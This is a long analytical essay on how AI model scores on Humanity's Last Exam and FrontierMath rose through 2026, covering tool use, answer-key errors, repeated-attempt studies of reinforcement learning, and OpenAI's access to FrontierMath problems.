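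OpenAI's *Introducing deep research*, from February 2025, reports HLE scores of 9.1% for o1 and 26.6% for Deep Research, a jump of 17.5 points. According to a note below the table, only Deep Research could browse the web and run Python. The released o3, which belongs to the same family as the model behind Deep Research, scored 20.3% without tools. This is 11 points above o1, so the better model accounts for nearly two-thirds of the jump, and tools and the agent's special training account for the rest. With ordinary tools, o3 scored 24.9%, which suggests that letting an agent do research for up to half an hour added only about two points. This division is approximate because the exam lost some questions between the two tests and the two versions of o3 were probably not identical.

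After that jump, scores rose at much the same pace with tools and without them.

| | Early 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score without tools | 8.0% (o1) | 25.4% (Grok 4) | about 38% |
| Best score with tools | 26.6% (Deep Research) | 44.4% (Grok 4 Heavy) | 55.0% (Poetiq) |

The difference between the two rows stays between 17 and 19 points, although different models lead them and some of the leaders with tools also ran several agents at once. Tools raised scores, but the best score without them still rose by about 30 points in a year, so models were improving at the exam itself. Search-time contamination cannot have affected the scores without tools.

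Comparing scores without tools to scores with tools makes the rise look larger than it was. The rise from o1's 8.0% without tools to Claude Fable 5.2's 74.2% with tools in November 2026 is 66 points, compared with 48 points when starting from Deep Research, which also had tools.

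## Errors in the questions

Both tests contained far more faulty questions than their makers first estimated. In January 2026, for example, Epoch AI corrected a mistake in the statement of one of FrontierMath's public problems. Several models had given the right answer to the problem as written, 281718171540, but got no credit because the author had intended a different one.

These errors affect how large the rise in scores looks and when most of it seems to have happened. They can't explain why scores rose, because they were in the tests from the start.

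### How a wrong answer key changes a score

Suppose that a share e of a test's problems are unanswerable, because the stored answer is wrong or the statement doesn't say what its author meant. If a model solves a share t of the remaining problems, then

observed score = (1 − e) × t.

The table gives the observed score for several values of t, which one can think of as the true score.

| True score | Observed if 10% are unanswerable | Observed if 33% are unanswerable |
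|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 1.3% |
| 25% | 22.5% | 16.8% |
| 50% | 45% | 33.5% |
| 75% | 67.5% | 50.3% |
| 100% | 90% | 67% |

A model family that improves from 2% to 75% on a test without errors gains 73 points. If 10% of the problems are unanswerable, its score rises by 66 points instead, and if 33% are, by only 49. The later score is still 37.5 times the earlier one, because the errors reduce both by the same proportion. The errors also lower the highest possible score, so a model that solves every sound problem still appears to have a tenth or a third of the test left.

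In practice, a model sometimes gets credit on a faulty problem because it guesses the intended reading of an ambiguous statement or makes the same mistake as the author. The formula also assumes that errors are equally common in easy and hard problems. If most errors are in hard problems, they barely lower weak models' scores and mainly obscure the progress of strong models. If most are in easy problems, weak models lose a larger proportion of their score.

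### How the FrontierMath estimate grew from 5% to 42%

When FrontierMath launched, Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. They considered this comparable to the error rates of other major benchmarks, such as the image collection ImageNet. Epoch AI later gave its original estimate as 7%, counting fatal ambiguities and faults in the answer key or the checking script. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems, but assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

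On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. It believed that most of the flags were valid, but wanted people to check them thoroughly before it published new scores. A month later it released v2, with these changes:

| | Problems in v1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in v2 | Share of v1 with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
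| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch AI had listed no further corrections by 17 November.

The early reviews probably missed so many errors because checking a FrontierMath answer properly can take nearly as long as solving the problem. By 2026, models could solve many of the problems. When several models give the same answer and it differs from the stored one, as happened with the public problem, a reviewer can easily see that the problem is worth rechecking.

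The 42% is probably too high a value for e, because some of the faulty problems could be solved as written. By October 2025, models had collectively solved 165 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. If all 128 faulty problems in those tiers had been unanswerable, only 162 to 172 of the private problems would have been answerable, depending on how many of the faulty ones were public. Models would then have solved nearly all the answerable problems, or more than there were. The third of problems that Epoch AI's review flagged as having fatal errors is a better estimate of e, with 42% as an upper limit.

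### FrontierMath scores before and after the correction

Errors in questions lower the scores of the strongest models most, as Epoch AI's January 2026 corrections to two Tier 4 problems show. Weaker models lost no credit because they couldn't have solved either problem anyway. One error was in the grading script, and when Epoch AI regraded old answers, only GPT-5 Pro and four settings of GPT-5.2 gained credit. The other was in a problem's statement, so Epoch AI gave the corrected problem to every model that had scored above 10% on the tier. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at its high setting solved it.

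Comparisons between v1 and v2 are clearest for models that Epoch AI first tested after November 2025, when it raised the token limit. GPT-5 scored 27% on v1 at its high setting under the old limit, so a higher score on v2 might reflect the new limit as well as the corrections.

GPT-5.2 came out after the change. It scored 17% on Tier 4 in v1 at its highest ordinary setting and 32% in v2, nearly double, although the model had not improved. The v1 score is about eight of the 48 private problems. If all 19 faulty problems were private and unanswerable, 29 were sound. Eight of 29 is 28%, so the simple formula predicts the v2 score to within two problems.

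GPT-5.5 gained even more on Tier 4, from about 35% to about 73%, while the formula predicts only 59%. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 corrected problems, besides the 17 or so it had already solved, it would have reached 29 of 41, or 71%. The corrections can't quite explain the whole gain, so some of it must come from chance or different test settings.

The formula adds few points to scores near zero. AI World reported that o4-mini solved three problems on the original Tier 4, a score of 6.3%, and that Claude Sonnet 4, Grok-3 and GPT-4.1 scored 0%. The formula raises o4-mini to about 10% and leaves the others at zero. On Tiers 1–3, where o4-mini scored 19% in v1 at its medium setting, the formula gives 28% if a third of the problems were unanswerable and 33% if all the faulty ones were.

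Epoch AI does not seem to have retested the 2024 models on v2. Retesting them would probably make little difference, since a model that solved 2% of v1 would likely score only about 3% on v2.

If a third of the problems were unanswerable, the first jump on FrontierMath, from 2% to the 25.2% OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024, would be from 3% to 38% of the answerable problems. That is a rise of 35 points instead of 23. Either way, o3's score was nearly 13 times the earlier best.

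The errors hid a larger share of the later progress than of the early progress. On the log-odds scale, the same correction increases the December 2024 jump only from 2.8 to 3.0, but it increases the gain between GPT-5 (27%) and GPT-5.4 Pro (50%) from 1.0 to 1.5. The v1 scores therefore made the rise look more concentrated in its first few weeks than it was.

The errors also made the gains in 2026 look larger than they were. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1–3 corresponds to between 75% and 87% of the sound problems. The leading scores on v2 were above 90% by autumn, so most of the apparent gain of over 40 points came from repairing the test. On Tier 4, correcting the errors raises GPT-5.4 Pro's score from 38% to about 62%. That accounts for 24 of the 60 points between its original score and GPT-6 Astra's, and better models probably account for most of the rest.

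The errors also affected forecasts. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected that a model would score 70% on FrontierMath in the first half of 2026. The best score on Tiers 1–3 in that period was only 50%. But if a third of the problems were unanswerable, even a perfect model could have scored at most 67%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had probably passed 70% on the answerable ones. This limit may also explain much of Epoch AI's estimate that 2025 models would solve less than 70% of the problems no matter how many times they tried.

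### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its agents on the biology and chemistry questions. In 2025 it used human experts and AI to check the text-only questions in those subjects. It found that published research directly contradicted the answers to about 29% of them, with a margin of error of 3.7 points. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, FutureHouse also released a smaller set of questions it had vetted.

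Phan and colleagues responded by running their own check and revising their paper. They found that experts disagreed with the answers to about 18% of a similar set of questions, or 25% when a single expert's disagreement was enough to count. Much of the gap between 18% and 29% may therefore come from how much disagreement counts as an error. A question with a disputed answer is unsuitable for an exam that accepts only one answer, even though a conflicting paper doesn't prove that answer wrong.

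FutureHouse blamed the errors on the incentives for contributors, who could win money for questions that models failed. But the difficulty filter would have raised the share of wrong answer keys even if every contributor was careful. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so the question nearly always passes the filter. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts passed. If 5% of the 70,000 had wrong keys and all of those passed, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. Reviewers could then have removed some of them, but they did not have to check long solutions.

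The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined all 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, across every subject, for Alibaba. Outside experts first judged each question, answer and written solution. Several models then each tried the question eight times, and Alibaba's own reviewers made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions unchanged.

Two independent teams of experts then proposed repairs to questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, trying to keep what each question was meant to test. Alibaba's reviewers chose or combined the proposals, producing 1,143 repaired questions. They classed the other 689 as uncertain, for example because experts still disagreed or the answer depended on an unstated assumption.

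One faulty question was about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model. A draft model proposes tokens, and the target model accepts each one with probability

min(1, P_target / P_draft),

where the two P's are the probabilities that the models give to the token. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key said it was less than 1, because different calculations on a graphics chip can produce slightly different numbers. This may be true of real hardware, but it isn't a property of the algorithm, and a model that followed the formula would have lost the mark.

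The statement of one chemistry question listed the wrong molecular masses for a complex of three protein molecules and three lipids, so no lipid could give the right total. With corrected masses, the missing lipid weighs 1,501 daltons, which matches cardiolipin.

Many of the audit's repairs affected only the written solution, which is not used in scoring, so the audit does not mean that nearly three-quarters of the exam was wrong. Among the questions that failed the first check, reviewers judged 37% of the answers in mathematics and 38% in biology and medicine to be wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they usually could not decide whether the answer was right.

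### HLE scores after the repairs

Zhai and colleagues tested recent models on the text questions before and after the repairs, averaging five runs. The last two columns cover only questions whose statement or answer they changed.

| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, repaired version | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
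| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Dividing a model's gain on all the text questions by its gain on the changed ones gives the share of text questions that changed. This share is 26% for four of the five models and 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2, so about a quarter of the exam's text questions had a fault that could affect scores. That is between the HLE team's figure and FutureHouse's for biology and chemistry.

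The simple formula works less well here than on FrontierMath. It predicts that the strongest models will gain the most points, but Grok 4.1 Fast gained slightly more than Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's score was twice Grok's before the repairs and 1.7 times Grok's afterwards.

The changed questions were unusually easy for the weaker models. Grok solved 43% of them after the repairs, but only about 24% of the unchanged text questions. One would expect this if many of the changed questions had passed the difficulty filter because their answer keys were wrong rather than because they were hard.

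Scores may also have risen because the repairs favoured the models. Alibaba's reviewers used models to find suspicious answers and sometimes to suggest corrections, so the new keys may lean towards answers that models tend to give. Alibaba also tested some of its own Qwen models, but its competitors made all five models in the table, so simple self-interest is unlikely to explain their gains.

The repairs also make models look less overconfident. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error (the gap between confidence and accuracy) fell from 63 to 28. Across all the text questions, it fell only from 45 to 36, so wrong answer keys explain some, but not most, of the overconfidence that HLE measures.

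All the models in this comparison came out in late 2025 or early 2026, so the comparison doesn't show how much the launch models would have gained. They may have gained a lot, because when a key was wrong, a correct answer was marked as a mistake and the filter kept the question. If repairs raised o1's score on the changed questions by 12 points, about a third of what the newer models gained, its score on the whole exam would rise from 8% to about 11%. If o1 gained as much as Grok 4.1 Fast, its score on the whole exam would reach about 17%.

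On Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro leads o1 by about 32 points with the original answer keys. After the repairs, the lead would be about 37 points using the lower estimate of o1's score and 31 using the higher one. The rise in points is therefore about as large as it first looked, but the ratio of the two scores falls from five to between three and four and a half. On FrontierMath, the errors probably left the early ratio unchanged and made the rise in points look too small.

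HLE-Diamond is the organisers' refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge, according to Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations*. Of these, 272 include an image, about twice the share in the original exam. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* specifies one attempt per question without tools, and lists the original HLE as a legacy test. Artificial Analysis doesn't explain how the organisers chose the questions or rechecked the answers, so it is unclear how much of Claude Opus 5.5's 68% score comes from more accurate answer keys.

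Scores on the original exam may have little room left to rise. If 26% of its questions are faulty and a model matches the original answer key on a fifth of the faulty ones, as Claude Opus 4.6 did, it would score only about 79% even if it solved every sound question. If Anthropic used the original questions, Claude Fable 5.2's score of 74.2% with tools is close to that limit.

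## What repeated runs reveal

A model's score on a single attempt can rise because the model solves problems it couldn't solve before, or because it more reliably solves problems it used to solve only occasionally. In 2025, models still had plenty of room to become more reliable. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on FrontierMath Tier 4, the model solved six problems each time but eight in total, so it solved only four in both runs.

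Running a model many times on the same problems gives a rough idea of which ones it can solve at all. Epoch AI has done this on FrontierMath, and other researchers have done it with smaller models to test whether reasoning training teaches them anything new.

### GPT-5's 32 runs

In October 2025, Epoch AI made 32 runs of GPT-5 on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3, with the higher token limit and the medium setting, because a bug prevented it from using the high setting as intended. Experiments on other tests had suggested that pass@N rises by about the same amount each time the number of attempts doubles. If that continued indefinitely, a model would eventually solve every problem. The table also includes ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI ran 16 times.

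| Attempts | GPT-5: pass@N | GPT-5: problems solved | ChatGPT Agent: pass@N | ChatGPT Agent: problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 85 | 27% | 80 |
| 2 | 35% | 101 | 34% | 99 |
| 4 | 39% | 114 | 40% | 117 |
| 8 | 43% | 123 | 45% | 130 |
| 16 | 45% | 130 | 49% | 142 |
| 32 | 46% | 134 | — | — |

The first doubling of GPT-5's attempts added 5.4 points and the last added only 1.5. The gain shrank by about one point with each doubling, so Epoch AI expected another half a point from 64 attempts and nothing from further doublings. This would put GPT-5's limit below 50%, although Epoch AI could not rule out very slow growth that never stops.

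In 32 runs, GPT-5 solved 134 problems at least once and never solved the other 156. A typical run solved about 63% of the 134, or 29% of all the problems. If GPT-5 had had a 29% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them at least once in 32 runs.

As a check, Epoch AI randomly chose ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each. All 1,000 attempts failed, so its average chance of success on these problems was probably below 0.3% per attempt. But a model with a chance that small could still solve a problem given enough attempts. Epoch AI gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which GPT-5 gets right half the time. GPT-5 would solve the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts on average, and would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it. In 132 attempts, the total each of the ten problems received, it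 would have only a 12% chance.

Using 32 times as much inference compute on repeated attempts raised GPT-5's score by only 17 points, even though a problem counted as solved if any attempt was correct. More attempts alone could not have raised GPT-5's score to the levels that models reached in 2026.

### What all the models could solve together

Epoch AI then combined these 32 runs with 95 others, including 16 of ChatGPT Agent, 20 of o4-mini and 52 standard runs of models from various companies. Together, the runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models solved many of the same problems, and GPT-5's 32 runs solved only one that no other system had solved.

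ChatGPT Agent was the exception, solving 14 problems that no other system had solved. Epoch AI attributes this to web search, which no other system in the pool had. Models can't simply look up the answers to FrontierMath problems, but some problems require adapting an obscure result. A model that doesn't know the result may fail on every attempt if it can't search for it. The table fits this explanation, since ChatGPT Agent solved five fewer problems than GPT-5 with one attempt but 12 more with 16 attempts. Search may not be the only reason, because OpenAI also trained the agent differently and ran it on its own scaffold. Still, this is some evidence that a different method can solve problems that more attempts do not.

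To estimate the most these models could solve between them, Epoch AI started with the 57% of problems they had already solved. It added one percentage point for further runs of GPT-5, six for further runs of ChatGPT Agent and another six for the other models, for a total of 70%. It assumed that none of these gains would overlap, which makes the total generous, but the last six points are little more than a guess.

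### Testing the limit against later models

The Decoder reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 in 2026. The forecast covered only the models of October 2025, so this result does not contradict it. Its score also came from the corrected version of the test. Digital Applied (2026) reported that scores rose on that version, while the ranking of models stayed similar.

The correction changes what the 70% limit means. If a third of the 290 problems were faulty, as Epoch AI's review suggested, and no model had solved any of those, then only about 193 were solvable. The 2025 models had together solved 165 of them, or 85%. About 97 of the 125 unsolved problems would have been faulty. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at ten of the unsolved problems, and about eight of those would have been faulty too, which would make that check a poor test of GPT-5's ability to solve valid problems.

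These rough figures suggest that much of the later rise on Tiers 1–3 could come from models solving problems more reliably. On the same assumptions, GPT-5 solved 44% of the sound problems in one attempt and 69% in 32 attempts. All the models together solved 85%, close to Fable 5's score in a single run. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on v1 is about 145 problems, and these too could all be among the 165 that earlier models had solved.

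Whether it did is unclear, because Epoch AI does not seem to have published a breakdown for Tiers 1–3, though it has published one for Tier 4. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run in January 2026, models had solved 13 Tier 4 problems in total. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those and four that no model had solved before, according to Epoch AI. Its total of 15 was six more than the previous record for a single run, and the newly solved problems account for four of those six. Joel Hass, who wrote one of the four, suggested a harder version of his problem, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too.

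GPT-5.4 Pro's record a few months later was mostly a gain in reliability. It solved 18 problems, only one of which no model had solved before. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis was that the model solved that one by finding a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. Epoch AI also ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 ten times at its highest setting. Together, those runs solved 38% of the problems, the same share as GPT-5.4 Pro solved in one run, including another problem that no model had solved before. If the Pro version differs mainly in thinking for longer, the extra computation let it solve about as many problems in one run as the ordinary model solved in ten, with the advantage that it chose a single answer to each problem itself.

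The clearest sign of progress on previously unsolved problems came later in 2026. After the GPT-5.4 runs, models had solved 20 Tier 4 problems. By September they had solved all 41 private problems in v2, at least 21 of them for the first time. Epoch AI had corrected 12 problems in the tier. Even if all 12 were among those 21, models had solved at least nine unchanged problems that no earlier run, including the ten by GPT-5.4, had solved. Either better methods or more computation could explain this.

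### Whether reasoning training teaches anything new

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, asked the same question about reasoning training itself. They took openly available base models, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and compared each with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning. Both got up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. If c of a model's n attempts at a problem are correct, its estimated pass@k on that problem is

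1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all wrong.

The trained models were ahead on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. In one experiment, Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and tested it on 821 others:

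| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

An example with invented numbers shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Training raises that chance to 50% on 60% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model scores 30% and the base model 5%. With 16 attempts, they score 60% and 56%. With 32, the trained model still scores 60%, but the base model scores 81%.

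On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, one base model solved 23 at least once, and the version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce. But they found that training a small model on a stronger model's solutions raised its score at every number of attempts.

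If this conclusion is right, a new training method could still have caused the rise in scores. FrontierMath and HLE scores normally count one attempt per question, so a method that makes rare successes common will raise them even if the model learns nothing new. It also reduces the need for extra attempts. But if the base model sets the limit, more reinforcement learning will eventually stop helping, and developers will need to improve pre-training or have the model learn from a stronger one.

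### The problem of lucky answers

One objection is that base models often succeed by luck when they need many attempts to solve a problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Luck is much less of a concern on FrontierMath, because its answers are far harder to guess.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained with reinforcement learning, and had a smaller reasoning model check each chain of thought several times. When only the answer had to be correct, the base model caught up with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues had found. When the reasoning also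 had to be correct, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The gap was larger on AIME 2025, which took place after the base model's training data ended.

But the correction made little difference on two easier tests, and the trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, a set with many physics problems. Wen and colleagues suggest this was because its training covered only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

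Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the models' reasoning. Of the hardest AIME problems the base model solved, they could judge six, and five had at least one sound solution. For the trained model, the count was four of six. These samples are tiny, but the curves also crossed on programming problems, where a program has to pass a set of tests and rarely does so by luck. Lucky answers therefore explain part of the base models' success on AIME, but probably not the whole pattern.

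### Longer training and harder problems

Another objection is that the training was too short. The Omni-MATH experiment ran for 450 steps of 1,024 attempts each, or about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of the 5.3 million DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. Yue and colleagues leave open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with much more training.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports longer training, with thousands of steps on mathematics and then programming. On recent programming problems, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored about 10% higher than its starting model at every number of attempts from 1 to 1,024. It also solved 30 problems in one set of these and 23 in another that the starting model had failed in all 64 attempts. The gain on AIME 2024 was only three such problems.

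The starting model had already been trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. That alone doesn't explain the result, because Yue and colleagues found the usual crossing when they tested DeepCoder, which another team had trained from the 14-billion-parameter model of the same series. The quality of the training problems may explain part of the difference. *AceReason-Nemotron* reports that some of DeepCoder's problems had tests so weak that wrong programs could pass them, and that adding such problems to its own model's training made that model worse.

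*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. It proposes that early training concentrates on solutions the model already favours, which can narrow the range of problems it solves, and that prolonged training then leads it to explore and solve more. But more training on the same problems can also reduce how many problems a model solves in repeated attempts. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes over one set of problems. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, its pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

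Their explanation starts from the fact that a model with probability p of solving a problem has a pass@k of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A small increase in p raises this at a rate of

k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹,

which shrinks very quickly as p grows. If a model solves a problem once in eight training attempts, p is about 1/8, and its chance of failing 256 times in a row is (7/8)²⁵⁶, or about one in 700 trillion. Further training on that problem can't improve pass@256, but it can still make the model favour one approach at the expense of others. The estimate of p is rough, since a single success may be luck, but the argument explains why most of the training helps pass@1 at best.

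Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during ordinary training. But the model became unable to solve a larger number of other problems, so the total fell. When they trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A fall in pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

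Such problems are hard to train on with DeepSeek's formula, because the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) addressed this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by training in three rounds. In each round, they found the problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts, showed it a teacher's worked solutions to about 20 of them, and then continued with reinforcement learning. Averaged over five models, this raised pass@256 by 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Of 538 cases in which a model had failed a problem 256 times, 226 were solved after the new training, but the models could no longer solve 38 problems they had solved before.

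Part of this gain may come from fixing a simpler problem than weak reasoning. One of the five starting models solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on a single attempt, but Wen and colleagues considered the same model good enough to check AIME reasoning, so Cai and colleagues' test settings may have held it back. The worked solutions also came from outside the model, so the experiment combines reinforcement learning with learning from a teacher.

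A study of simple mazes gives a clearer example of new ability, though it is further from mathematics. *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports that an image-reading model did not solve mazes with at least five steps and two turns in any of 512 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solved about 10% of the mazes with two turns. The gain disappeared on much longer mazes.

Tools may also make a difference. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model trained by reinforcement learning to search a collection of texts. On 100 questions where the second search depends on what the first one finds, the model solved 81 at least once in 64 attempts, up from 77 before training. It gained five questions and lost one, which could easily be chance. On 100 mathematics problems without tools, it gained three and lost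 three. Instead training the model to imitate expert searches for the same training questions lowered its total on the search questions to 73, so the benefit, if real, came from the model's own trial and error.

These results make it harder to treat method and scale as competing explanations. More reinforcement learning seems to extend what a model can solve when developers choose problems at the edge of its ability and check the answers well. When they repeat familiar problems, it seems mostly to improve reliability. All of this evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion parameters, on tests much easier than FrontierMath. By July 2025, xAI was using as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, far more than any of these experiments used.

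## Whether the questions stayed secret

OpenAI owns the problems in FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and has the answers to most of them. If its models learned those answers, their scores would be weak evidence about training methods or computation. The available checks found no sign of this, but they are too small to rule out a modest advantage. They also can't show whether OpenAI used its scores on the problems to decide how to train later models.

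### OpenAI's funding and access

Nat Friedman, a technology investor, paid for a pilot version of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which commissioned 300 problems. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI may test any company's models on these problems and publish the results, but it can't give the questions or answers to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

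The agreement also required Epoch AI to get permission before publicly disclosing OpenAI's role. Epoch AI asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3 on 20 December. It then added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, without mentioning there that OpenAI owned the problems or had the answers.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's involvement either. They had signed non-disclosure agreements, and Epoch AI had told them not to email the problems or work on them in online editors. It had told some of them that an AI company was paying, but not which one. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its agreement with OpenAI would have allowed it to tell all of them that an AI company was paying.

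The arrangement became widely known in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI, apologised and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to be open with contributors. Besiroglu also disclosed a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems. Neither organisation seems to have published a written version.

Besiroglu added that Epoch AI had a *holdout set*, a group of problems that OpenAI had not seen and that allowed independent checks. But the set was still in development, according to Elliot Glazer. Epoch AI then said in a fuller statement that OpenAI would receive the text of 50 problems but not their solutions. OpenAI would own these problems too, although Besiroglu had said in December that the holdout set had independent funding.

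By the time Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 in 2026, OpenAI had the statements of all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI held out the other 53 solutions. OpenAI also funded Tier 4, where it had the statements and solutions of 28 of the 48 private problems. Epoch AI held out both for the other 20. Holding out the statements as well as the solutions gives better protection, because a company that has only a problem's statement can still pay a mathematician to solve it.

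### OpenAI's account

Nat McAleese of OpenAI responded that the company had not used FrontierMath at all to guide the development of o1 or o3. McAleese said it had not trained on data derived from the benchmark, inspired by it or aimed at it. He also said that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after fixing its training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

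The dates give this account some support. OpenAI tested o3 on a set of 180 problems dated 26 November 2024, only 24 days before the announcement. Glazer also believed the score was genuine. But only OpenAI can check what it trained on, and McAleese's statement covers only o1 and o3. OpenAI had access to the problems throughout the development of GPT-5 and its successors, and does not seem to have given an equally detailed account of those models.

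The holdout set was created too late to check the December score of 25.2%. Epoch AI withheld solutions only from a later batch of problems, according to the conflict of interest statement by Besiroglu and colleagues, so OpenAI had access to the answers to all 180 earlier problems. Epoch AI had planned to test o3 on the holdout set but does not seem to have published a separate score for it.

### What a developer receives during a test

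Problems can also reach a developer through the tests themselves. When Epoch AI tests a model through its developer's API, the first message contains the full problem statement, as Epoch AI's published prompt shows. The model's reasoning, Python code, the code's output and the submitted answer also pass through the developer's computers.

The stored answer stays with Epoch AI, so the developer doesn't learn from a single run whether the model was right.

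Repeated runs could reveal more. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in 6 of 32 attempts and gives 26 different wrong answers in the rest. Because FrontierMath answers are hard to guess, the one that appears six times is probably correct, although a tempting mistake can also repeat, such as 5¹⁸ + 1 in the curve problem. OpenAI could in principle have identified many answers this way from Epoch AI's 32 runs of GPT-5. For a problem the model never solves, the developer gets only the statement and some failed attempts.

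The 20 held-out problems in Tier 4 are only partly secret. Epoch AI never gave OpenAI a copy, but it sends the problem statements to OpenAI's computers whenever it tests an OpenAI model on the full tier. A company that collected the problems from stored requests would take a serious risk, since doing so could break its promises to customers and an employee might expose it. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this with FrontierMath.

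### Safeguards and their limits

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, use the term *mutual privacy* for the challenge of protecting both a developer's model and a tester's questions. Most current safeguards require the tester to trust the developer or another company.

The simplest protection is a promise not to train on a customer's data, which developers commonly make to businesses that use their APIs. The developer may still store the text for some time, and the promise doesn't necessarily stop staff from reading it. Under *zero data retention*, the company also agrees to delete each request after answering it. A tester usually can't verify the deletion, but a company that has deleted the problems can't later decide to use them.

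Running a test by hand in a web app keeps the questions no more secret than using the API, because the same company receives the same text either way. It may make them less secret, since some companies train on conversations in their consumer apps unless the user opts out. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.2 Pro on the ChatGPT website, but says it did so because API requests kept timing out.

*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a blind test of a Google DeepMind system that coordinates several Gemini agents. Epoch AI entered the Tier 4 problems and collected the answers itself, and the system's developers saw neither the problems nor the agents' work. This kept the developers from adjusting the system to suit the problems, but Google's computers still had to process the text of the problems. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems, a record at the time, including three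 that no system had solved before. It had no token limit, so the score is not directly comparable with those from Epoch AI's standard scaffold.

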